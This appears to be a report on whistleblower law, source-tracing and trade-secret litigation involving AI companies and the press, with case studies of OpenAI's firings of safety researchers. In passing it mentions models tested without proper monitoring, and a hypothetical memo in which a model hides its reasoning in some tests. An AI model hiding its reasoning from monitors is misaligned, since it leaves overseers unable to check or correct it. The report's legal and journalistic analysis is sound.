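Employment in almost every American state is "at will", so an employer can fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, or without giving a reason. A fired insider therefore needs a specific law that makes the firing illegal. Whistleblower statutes do this, but most of them list the people she may report to, and journalists are rarely on the list. Legislators wrote the lists this way to get evidence to officials who could act on it. A report to an official can also stay confidential while someone checks it, whereas a news story may harm a company before anyone has shown that the accusation is true.

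The Supreme Court read the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 finance law, strictly in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, sued under the act after he told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law and the company fired him. All nine justices ruled against him because the act defines a whistleblower as somebody who reports to the SEC, and he had only complained internally. An insider who had told only a newspaper would lose for the same reason.

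Another financial law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects staff at publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Boeing fired two auditors who had given information to a Seattle newspaper. The auditors argued that a news story could alert Congress or regulators to the problem. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected that argument because Congress could have included the media among the protected recipients and had not. Anthropic's employees should now come under this law because the company's shares trade publicly, but under *Tides* it would not protect them for going to the press.

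Some laws do protect people who go to the press. The US law for federal civil servants protects many disclosures without naming a recipient, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled under it for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on overnight flights. A 2019 European Union directive protects employees who go public about breaches of certain EU laws if they first told the authorities and the authorities did not act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive is close to what the signers of the 2024 right to warn letter wanted.

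California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gave the signers only part of that. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to act. The report must concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The largest AI companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report and update them monthly on the response. An engineer on the sales team who sees the same email as a safety researcher may not be covered, and neither is covered if they send it to a reporter.

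The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply across the country and to many more employees. It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law had been broken, and would stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up these rights. But its list of recipients includes only regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, not reporters. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

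Labour law contains the main exception. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, which can include talking to journalists, but what they say must be connected to those issues. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Engineers who told a reporter that managers were making them work through the night to finish safety tests would have a fair claim to protection. If they said only that the model was dangerous, a court might treat this as an unprotected attack on the product. The act does not protect supervisors.

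| Law | Whom it covers | Protected recipients | Is talking to a reporter protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report possible securities violations | The SEC | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of publicly traded companies | Supervisors, federal agencies, Congress | No, under *Tides* |
| SB 53 | AI company staff who work on the gravest risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | No |
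| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI company staff and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside the company | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees who aren't supervisors | Anyone, if the subject is pay or working conditions | Sometimes |

An insider who reports to an authority as well as to a journalist has a claim if the company fires her because of the report to the authority, but the company will say it fired her for talking to the press. It can also sue her for breaking her nondisclosure agreement or revealing trade secrets. Federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who reveals it to a reporter.

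### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024 The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not say what the men were alleged to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign spies were too weak, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the November 2023 letter demanding that the board resign. By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything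 sensitive. He said the company had objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, and noted that OpenAI had not replied more than a week after the interview. The company later told The New York Times that it had not dismissed him over his security concerns. Izmailov has said very little in public. Neither man was fired for a proven leak to the press. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI considered sharing a document with friendly researchers to be a leak, and it took the same view in 2026.

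### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of how OpenAI investigated and fired the researchers. OpenAI treated The Information's September article on Astra as a possible leak of design details and set out to find the source. Its security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats. It suspected them of giving details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Investigators found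 that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with him.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who work on security often don't want a permanent record of their conversations, and the setting also deletes messages that might have cleared the people who used it. OpenAI itself had let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, so some conversations with them were part of the job.

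California generally forbids employers to ask for employees' private messages unless the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. An employee who refuses may still lose her job. Contacting reporters through Signal on a personal phone, as sources are advised to do, protects them from a company that monitors its own network, but much less from one that asks to see the phone.

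Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* that, in its first public explanation on 1 October, OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company also told CBS News that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not name the researchers or describe what they had shared.

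On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR, according to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end METR's work or restrict its access. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators. They also said the abrupt dismissals were frightening colleagues who might otherwise speak up.

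Each of them described a different reason for being fired. Korbak said the company told him, without details or anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said a manager told him on his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department hadn't done so. Her account fits the word "accessing" in OpenAI's first statement.

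OpenAI answered the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

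Neither side has produced conclusive evidence. OpenAI has published no message, document or policy showing a violation. It could have decent reasons, since details might reveal the design it was trying to protect or expose it to a lawsuit. Balesni invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing and predicted it wouldn't. The researchers deny sharing confidential information, but they don't deny talking to outsiders, so the dispute may depend on what OpenAI considered confidential. The company has never publicly accused any of them of talking to The Information, even though the article prompted the investigation.

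OpenAI also had grounds to worry about spying. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company disclosed in October that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. A company that tightens its controls against spies, as Aschenbrenner had urged, will also make whistleblowing harder, and the same investigators may handle both spies and whistleblowers.

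SB 53 probably would not help the three researchers. Korbak and Balesni probably did the kind of work it covers, but METR and Greenblatt are not among the recipients to whom it protects disclosures. The researchers would have to show that OpenAI fired them because they had warned their superiors about a catastrophic danger, but so far they have spoken mainly about their contacts outside the company.

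On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the case. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. The letter also cited New York Times reporting that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast. The signatories were in the minority and could not force an answer, but Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and their committee chairs will then be able to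 subpoena the company.

The firings may have scared some people, but they did not end the leaks. The Axios story on unreleased models appeared the following month with more than two dozen sources.

### Subpoenas to nonprofits and a request for notebooks

Companies can also use lawsuits to look for sources outside the company. While defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. They included Encode, which had supported SB 53, and The Midas Project, a watchdog that had helped compile the *OpenAI Files*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company wanted Encode's communications about the bill with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. It wanted all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees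 and other advocacy groups.

Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of the Musk case. He said Encode had sided with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had ties to him or other competitors. That was a reasonable question, since Musk was both a litigant and a rival, but OpenAI could have answered it by asking about funding. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said he would gladly have told the company that Musk didn't pay him. A list of former employees who had spoken to a watchdog would have been far more useful for identifying critics than for tracing Musk's money.

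Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly and said that doing so might put his career at risk. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us", but warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and recalled the damage its secret exit agreements had done.

Encode objected to OpenAI's demand for documents about SB 53, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI never followed up. When a company lets a demand lapse, no judge rules on whether it was proper, and the recipient has still paid for a lawyer. Insiders often talk to advocacy groups before they talk to the press, but shield laws protect journalists and may not cover those groups. A watchdog that publishes its own investigations might claim to be a news organisation, as the Apple websites did, but it would have to persuade a court.

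OpenAI made a more direct request in the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against it in December 2023 over the use of its articles to train models. In July 2024 OpenAI asked the court to make the newspaper hand over reporters' notes, interview memos and other records behind the articles in the suit. It argued that copyright protects only original expression, so it was entitled to check which parts the reporters had created themselves. The Times called the request harassment and said a reporter's notebook has no bearing on whether copyright protects the published article.

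Because copyright is federal law, the limited federal privilege applied. In New York's federal courts, someone who wants confidential material from a journalist must show that it is highly relevant, necessary to the case and unavailable elsewhere. Notes that involve no confidential source get less protection. The test would probably have kept most sources' names out of OpenAI's hands, since a source's identity is little evidence of who wrote an article. But a newspaper benefits from the test only if it fights the request, which a small newsroom may not be able to afford.

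### How companies find the source

A company seldom needs a court to identify a source, because it already owns most of the evidence. Its systems record who opened, printed, copied or forwarded a file, which gives investigators a first list of suspects. They can then use the contents of the story to shorten it. Suppose an article quotes a slide that 500 employees had opened, repeats a remark from a meeting that 40 people attended, and describes a test result that only a dozen knew about that week. Each detail alone leaves a dozen or more suspects, but perhaps only two or three people fit all three. OpenAI's custom version of ChatGPT for tracing leaks could make such comparisons much faster than a human investigator.

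Metadata, the information about a file or message other than its content, can also help identify a source. Without reading any messages, investigators may learn who created a document, when a phone contacted a newsroom, or that two accounts exchanged messages the night before publication. The LinkedIn order sought this sort of record.

The FBI combined these methods in 2017 to find Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor who had sent a secret report to The Intercept. The outlet gave the government a copy while trying to confirm that the report was real. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out of the building. Logs showed that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had used her work computer to send The Intercept an unrelated email about a podcast. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. A leak from an AI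 company would more likely end in a dismissal or a lawsuit, and the company would need much less proof for either than a prosecutor needs.

Investigators can also identify the wrong person. Someone whose name appears on every list may have told a colleague, who then called the reporter. Her employer can fire her even if it isn't sure she was the source. If the reporter clears her, that narrows the search for the real source.

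A newsroom can lower the risk to a source by describing a document without reproducing it, leaving out details that only a few people knew, and waiting until more staff have seen the information. These steps also make a story harder for readers to check. Piper could publish OpenAI's standard exit papers at little risk to her sources, but only ten people may have read a test report on an unreleased model, and printing a page of it could identify the source.

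## Can an AI company sue a news outlet for publishing its confidential documents?

A company that can't find the source, or has already fired them, may sue the news outlet. If the documents are genuine, a libel suit will usually fail because the story is true, so the company would have to sue over the disclosure of its secrets. In the United States, a judge would almost certainly refuse to stop the story. The outlet would also have a good defence against paying damages if it got the documents honestly and they matter to the public, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that defence covers trade secrets.

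### Stopping a story before it runs

A prior restraint is a court order that forbids publication in advance. In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in *New York Times v. United States*. It held that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption" against its constitutional validity, and that the government had not justified this one.

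The opinion did not state what would justify a restraint. Justice William Brennan suggested the exception was extremely narrow, and gave the location of troops in wartime as an example. He thought a judge could never block a story on "surmise or conjecture" about its effects. Justice Potter Stewart asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government still delayed the Times for about two weeks while the courts considered the case. The ruling covers only orders that prevent publication, so it does not stop a company from seeking damages later.

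A company has a harder time blocking publication than the government does, since it is usually protecting money and reputation. *Publishing Trade Secrets*, a guide for publishers from the Digital Media Law Project, describes how a meatpacking company got a court order in 1994 to keep CBS from showing undercover footage of its plant. Justice Harry Blackmun suspended the order because possible economic harm was not enough to justify it. He acted alone, so the decision has little weight as precedent.

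The government did win one such order. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had published similar material. A leaked AI document that explained how to make a pathogen or break widely used encryption could lead to a similar lawsuit, and the government would be a greater threat to the news outlet than the company would.

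### Damages after publication

The main protection against damages comes from *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During pay talks at a Pennsylvania high school, somebody secretly recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials. One said that if school board members didn't raise their offer, the union would have to "blow off their front porches". The recording turned up in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to Fred Vopper, a radio commentator who played it on air. The officials sued under wiretapping laws that forbid people to disclose calls they have reason to know were recorded illegally.

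The Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the majority relied on three facts:

- he had played no part in the illegal recording
- he had obtained the tape lawfully, even though someone else had made it unlawfully
- the conversation concerned a matter of public importance

The majority reasoned that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that it would be "quite remarkable" to silence a law-abiding person to discourage a lawbreaker. The three dissenters replied that people who intercept calls are hard to catch, so the law has to remove the market for their recordings.

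An AI company could argue that the ruling doesn't protect a newspaper that publishes its documents. The majority expressly left open whether a law could punish the disclosure of trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, joined only on narrow grounds, stressing that the call had raised a threat of physical harm. There was no majority without their votes, and the Media Law Resource Center (2012), an association for media lawyers, noted that their opinion potentially limits the ruling. But Breyer also pointed out that trade secret law permits disclosures relevant to public health or safety, which would help a newspaper with a document about a dangerous model.

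### What a trade secret claim requires

A company would probably sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act, or both. Both laws require the company to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. To count as a trade secret, the information must have economic value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

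The federal act also requires the secret to relate to a product or service in interstate commerce, and almost anything an AI company sells would qualify. Its definition of a trade secret excludes information that a rival could readily work out by proper means. California's definition has no such exclusion, so a defendant there has to raise the point as a defence.

A reporter can meet the last condition without stealing anything, by disclosing a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that the source had a duty to keep it. Much reporting based on leaks does this, and neither act has a general exception for journalists. A newsroom's best arguments are therefore that the document was never a trade secret, or that the First Amendment overrides the claim.

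American courts have considered both arguments, though seldom in a case against an established newspaper. In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), Ford sued Robert Lane, who had posted its internal documents on his website. The judge thought his anonymous sources were probably current or former Ford employees. She found that Lane had probably broken Michigan's trade secrets law, but refused to make him take the documents down because Ford's commercial interests could not justify a prior restraint. Her reasoning would not have protected Lane from damages.

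In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), by contrast, California's Supreme Court held that an order against publishing a trade secret could be constitutional. Andrew Bunner had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, and the industry body that licensed the encryption got an order against him. The court reasoned that the program was technical information with no bearing on a matter of public concern. In 2004, however, a lower court cancelled the order after finding that the program was no longer secret when Bunner posted it, since hundreds of other websites already had it. *Preliminary Injunctions & Trade Secrets* (2006), a law review article, argues for such orders because a website can destroy a secret at once by showing it to the whole world, and damages may not repair the loss.

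*O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the case over Apple's leaked product plans, also touched on the publisher's rights. Apple hadn't sued the websites, so the judges did not have to decide whether the sites were liable. But they distinguished a "purely private theft of secrets" from a journalistic disclosure, in a passage quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and wrote that trade secret rights should in principle give way when they conflict with free speech. That helps newsrooms in California, although the secret was only an unreleased device for connecting musical instruments to Apple's GarageBand software.

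In 2005, Apple directly sued Think Secret, a site run by a student named Nicholas Ciarelli, for publishing details of several unreleased products. They settled in 2007, so no court decided whether Ciarelli had broken the law. He closed the site but kept his sources secret.

The most useful ruling for the press came in 2019, after the Democratic National Committee (DNC) sued Russia, WikiLeaks and others over emails that Russian hackers had stolen in 2016. Its claims included breaches of federal and local trade secret laws, according to the opinion in the Caselaw Access Project. Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case. Crowell & Moring's *S.D.N.Y. Holds the 2016 DNC WikiLeaks Dump Did Not Violate* (2019) reports that he found publishing the alleged secrets did not violate the Defend Trade Secrets Act. He called the material "plainly of the type entitled to the strongest protection that the First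 Amendment offers", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The emails concerned a presidential election, and an AI company would argue that the design of a model deserves much less protection. The ruling also came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

### How a newsroom loses its protection

Reporters routinely ask people for confidential documents. Koeltl's ruling, quoted in Steptoe's *In Dismissing DNC Case, Judge Koeltl Emphasizes First Amendment Right to Publish*, allows them to ask even for documents they know are stolen, as long as they don't take part in the theft. He dismissed the claims partly because the DNC hadn't alleged that WikiLeaks took part. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act treats persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy as improper, and a company could argue that a reporter did this by pressing an engineer for a particular file. Reporters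 are safer asking sources what they know than telling them which files to copy.

Paying for access is riskier still. In July 2025 Apple sued Jon Prosser, a YouTuber who had shown recreations of its unreleased iOS 26 software. MacRumors' *Apple Agrees to Let Jon Prosser Formally Contest iOS 26 Leak Lawsuit* (2026) reports Apple's allegation that Michael Ramacciotti secretly got into an Apple engineer's phone and showed Prosser the software in exchange for payment. If Apple proves this, Prosser will find it hard to claim he was an innocent recipient. Apple also accuses him of breaking a federal law against computer intrusion, according to 9to5Mac's *In new court filing, Apple flags delays in Jon Prosser's response* (2026).

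Jon Prosser's lawyers now say that iOS 26 can't be a trade secret because Apple has released it (AppleInsider, 2026, *Prosser's lawyers try arguing that iOS 26 isn't a trade secret anymore*). This argument should help him against an order not to publish, but probably not against damages, since the software was secret when he showed it. Apple wants a trial in June 2027, and Prosser wants roughly another year to gather evidence (Levytam, 2026, *Jon Prosser Seeks One-Year Trial Delay in Apple Trade Secrets Case*).

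A reporter who breaks into a company's systems has almost no legal defence. In 1998 The Cincinnati Enquirer published an exposé of the fruit company Chiquita, based partly on voicemails that one of its reporters had accessed illegally. The newspaper paid Chiquita more than $10 million, apologised on its front page and renounced the articles, although Chiquita never had to prove to a jury that they were false.

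Newsrooms can also be liable for breaking promises. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was working for a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters court records about an opposing candidate after they promised not to name him. Their editors named him anyway, and he lost his job. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment didn't protect the newspapers from a law that applies to everyone's promises. Cohen eventually collected $200,000. An AI company would use the same reasoning against a reporter who had signed a nondisclosure agreement to see a model before its release. It might also argue that newspapers deserve no exemption from trade secret law, since that law applies to everyone. *Bartnicki* is the best answer, because the wiretapping law in that case applied to everyone too.

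### An exit contract, a safety memo and a set of weights

The tests give quite different results for three kinds of document an insider might leak. In each case, I assume the insider offered the document freely and the reporter had promised the company nothing.

| | Exit contract | Safety memo | Model weights or training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does secrecy give it economic value? | Very little | Some, mainly in technical details | A great deal |
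| Is it a matter of public concern? | Yes | Yes | The leak is; the files mostly aren't |
| Would a US court block publication? | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Quite possibly |
| Could the company win damages? | Very unlikely | Possible for technical details | Likely |

OpenAI's exit papers would not qualify as a trade secret because they lack the required economic value. The company went to some trouble to hide them, but a rival couldn't build a better model by reading them. The Digital Media Law Project cites a similar case in which a court held that a chief executive's email to staff about the company's financial difficulties was not a trade secret. OpenAI might have argued that the terms helped it keep staff, but courts don't usually count avoiding embarrassment as economic value. *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (Graves and Katyal, 2021) examines trade secret claims in disputes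 with a pressing public interest, and looks to the #MeToo movement and workplace protection laws for ways to limit them.

The hypothetical safety memo is a harder case. Suppose eight of its ten pages report that a model hid its reasoning in 14 of 200 tests, and the other two describe the training method. The company marked the memo confidential and sent it to 30 people, which is probably a reasonable effort to keep it secret. The training method is valuable to competitors, and even the test results have some value, since a rival could learn what to avoid. The reporter knew that her source had promised to keep such things secret. So the company has a plausible claim under the statute, and the outcome depends on the First Amendment.

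The eight pages on hidden reasoning are clearly of public concern, and the reporter obtained them lawfully, so *Bartnicki* should protect her if a court extends it to trade secrets. The company would reply that Breyer and O'Connor relied on an unusual threat to people's safety, and that a model misbehaving in a test has hurt nobody. The two pages on training look more like the DVD program Bunner posted. A careful newsroom would leave them out, because readers don't need the training details to understand the warning.

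A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. They are about as clear a trade secret as a company can have. Readers would learn almost nothing from them, and publishing them could let people use the model without its safeguards. A court could therefore follow the 2003 *Bunner* ruling and order the newsroom to take them down. Under the federal act, a jury can award the company its losses, and the judge can add up to twice that amount if the disclosure was wilful and malicious. If the company lost $50 million, the newsroom could owe up to $150 million, plus legal fees.

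Under the reasoning of the 2004 *Bunner* decision, an order against one newsroom would achieve little if hundreds of sites had already copied the weights. But a newspaper can report that weights have leaked without hosting them. The case for publishing training code is stronger than for the weights and weaker than for the memo. Ten lines that switch off a safety test might be the best evidence of wrongdoing in a story, and a newsroom would have a much stronger case for printing them than for printing the whole program.

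A company's own carelessness can also weaken its claim. In March 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) described close to 3,000 unpublished files, including details of an unreleased model, that Anthropic had left where anyone with some technical knowledge could fetch them without a password. After Fortune told Anthropic about the files, the company closed off access, blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Anthropic would have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the files secret. Still, information that appears online briefly can remain a trade secret, so an outlet can't assume that whatever it finds on an open server is safe to print.

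### Britain and the European Union

British judges are more willing than American judges to block a story. A company can sue for breach of confidence if it can show that the information was confidential, that there was a duty to keep it confidential, and that it was used without authorisation. A newspaper that knows its source broke a duty of confidence usually takes on that duty itself, but it can argue that publication is in the public interest. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge should generally refuse to stop publication before trial unless the company is likely to win at trial. This test is easier to meet than the American one because the company doesn't have to show extraordinary harm.

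One British case closely resembles that of the safety memo. In 1984, the Court of Appeal allowed the Daily Express to publish papers that two former employees had taken from the maker of a breath-testing machine. The papers cast doubt on the accuracy of the machine, which police were using to prosecute drivers. The judges held that the public interest could outweigh confidentiality even if the company had done nothing wrong. But in 2018 the same court temporarily stopped The Telegraph from reporting allegations of harassment by a businessman, partly because several of the people involved had signed nondisclosure agreements. Two days later a member of the House of Lords named him in Parliament as Philip Green, who denied unlawful behaviour. An insider at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might therefore do better to approach an American newspaper, although a company can also sue a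 foreign outlet in Britain over what the outlet publishes there.

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive includes an explicit exception for the press, which the American statutes lack. National courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant disclosed the information to exercise freedom of expression and information, including media freedom, or to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. Courts in each country decide what qualifies, and a judge could find that a company's lawful but risky training method isn't misconduct. Sandeen (2020) observes that scholars have written much more about protecting trade secrets than about the public's right to information.

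### What it costs to win

A newsroom can spend years and a lot of money defending a story that the law protects. Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws to prevent this. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit meant to punish or silence speech. California's law lets a publisher ask the judge to dismiss a claim early, usually before the company can demand the publisher's records. If the claim arises from speech on a public issue, the company must show that it has a real chance of winning. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the company pays the publisher's legal fees.

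However, federal courts in California don't apply that law to federal claims, so a company could avoid it by suing only under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The newsroom would then have to rely on an ordinary motion to dismiss and would probably have to pay its own lawyers. The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, but it covers only cases with a cross-border element.

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. The Times chose to bring those cases, and few other newsrooms could afford them. Media Matters, a nonprofit that monitors the press, had far less choice about going to court. In 2023 it reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued it in Texas, and Media Matters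 laid off staff the following year. By mid-2025 it had incurred about $15 million in legal fees, The New York Times reported. The dispute concerned how Media Matters had produced its findings rather than leaked documents, but X now belongs to the same business as Musk's AI company.

The possibility of a lawsuit can be enough to delay a story. In 1995 CBS held back an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive who had signed a confidentiality agreement. Its lawyers feared that his old employer would sue the network for tortious interference, which means deliberately causing someone to break a contract. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published Wigand's testimony. An AI company could also sue a news outlet for tortious interference, without having to show that the published document contained a trade secret.

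Companies can also look for a friendlier court or use a different law. An Indian court made Reuters take down an investigation of Appin, a company accused of hacking for hire. Techdirt, a technology news site, refused a demand to remove its own article about the affair, but several other publications gave in. Reuters eventually got the order overturned and put its story back online. Companies can also use copyright law, because social networks often remove material after a complaint without waiting for a judge. Techdirt also reports that in August 2026 the journalist Stephen Totilo was locked out of his X account after a copyright notice on behalf of the games company Take-Two. He had posted publicly available court documents. An AI company could send such a notice over a leaked memo. The newsroom could reply that quoting the memo was fair use, but its post might be offline by then.

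### Has an AI company tried it?

As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have sued a news outlet for publishing leaked documents, or to have publicly threatened to. OpenAI apologised after Vox published its exit documents. When The Information reported on Astra's design, OpenAI disputed the story and investigated its own staff. Companies may have made private legal threats by letter, and an outlet that dropped a story after receiving one would have little reason to announce it.

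AI companies use trade secret law against competitors and former employees. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging a scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices (Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). OpenAI replied in October that one of its former workers had taken files on an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Trade secret law was written for disputes like these, between companies that can profit from each other's secrets.

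Suing a newspaper would be a worse bet for an AI company. The complaint would confirm that the documents were real and draw more readers to them. To prove its case, the company would have to explain which parts were valuable and how it had protected them. The newspaper's lawyers could demand related internal records and question executives under oath, which is how much of the evidence about Altman's firing became public in Musk's lawsuit. A company with a weak case might still sue to scare off other newsrooms, and the threat would affect a small outlet much more than The New York Times.

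## Do newsrooms' financial ties to AI companies affect their coverage?

AI companies pay many newsrooms. OpenAI has contracts with the owners of Vox, The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and The New Yorker, all of which have published damaging stories about it. An insider choosing a reporter might worry that this money will soften her story or stop it from running. Studies of other industries show that advertisers and owners can influence coverage, but nobody appears to have tested whether AI money does. Stories published since 2023 suggest that the money hasn't stopped big exposés, but the published record can't include stories that editors dropped.

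### Licensing deals

In a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles. The company may train its models on them, or show summaries and links to people who ask about the news. The Associated Press (2023) reported its own early deal with OpenAI, which covered part of its text archive. The table lists the main deals with publishers whose reporters cover AI companies. Most of it comes from Tobitt's *News generative AI deals revealed* (2026), and the dates of the OpenAI deals are within a day of those in J.S. Held's *AI Content Licensing Deals for Textual Works*.

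| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | OpenAI | July 2023 | Undisclosed |
| Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider) | OpenAI | December 2023 | Undisclosed |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | Undisclosed |
| News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| The Atlantic | OpenAI | May 2024 | Undisclosed |
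| Vox Media (Vox, The Verge) | OpenAI | May 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Condé Nast (The New Yorker, Wired) | OpenAI | August 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Axios | OpenAI | January 2025 | Undisclosed, but included money for four local newsrooms |
| The Washington Post | OpenAI | April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
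| Associated Press | Anthropic | November 2026 | Undisclosed |

Anthropic held out the longest before paying a news publisher. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) cites an Adweek report that the company signed with the Associated Press just before the November 2026 midterm elections to get polling data for its Claude model. The Associated Press depends on such contracts more than most news organisations do, because licensing brings in most of its revenue. It also has a deal with Google, and in May 2026 it agreed to license election data to OpenAI through 2028 (Variety, *Associated Press, OpenAI Strike Deal for Election Data*). Apple signed up more than 20 news organisations that November (Editor and Publisher, *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*).

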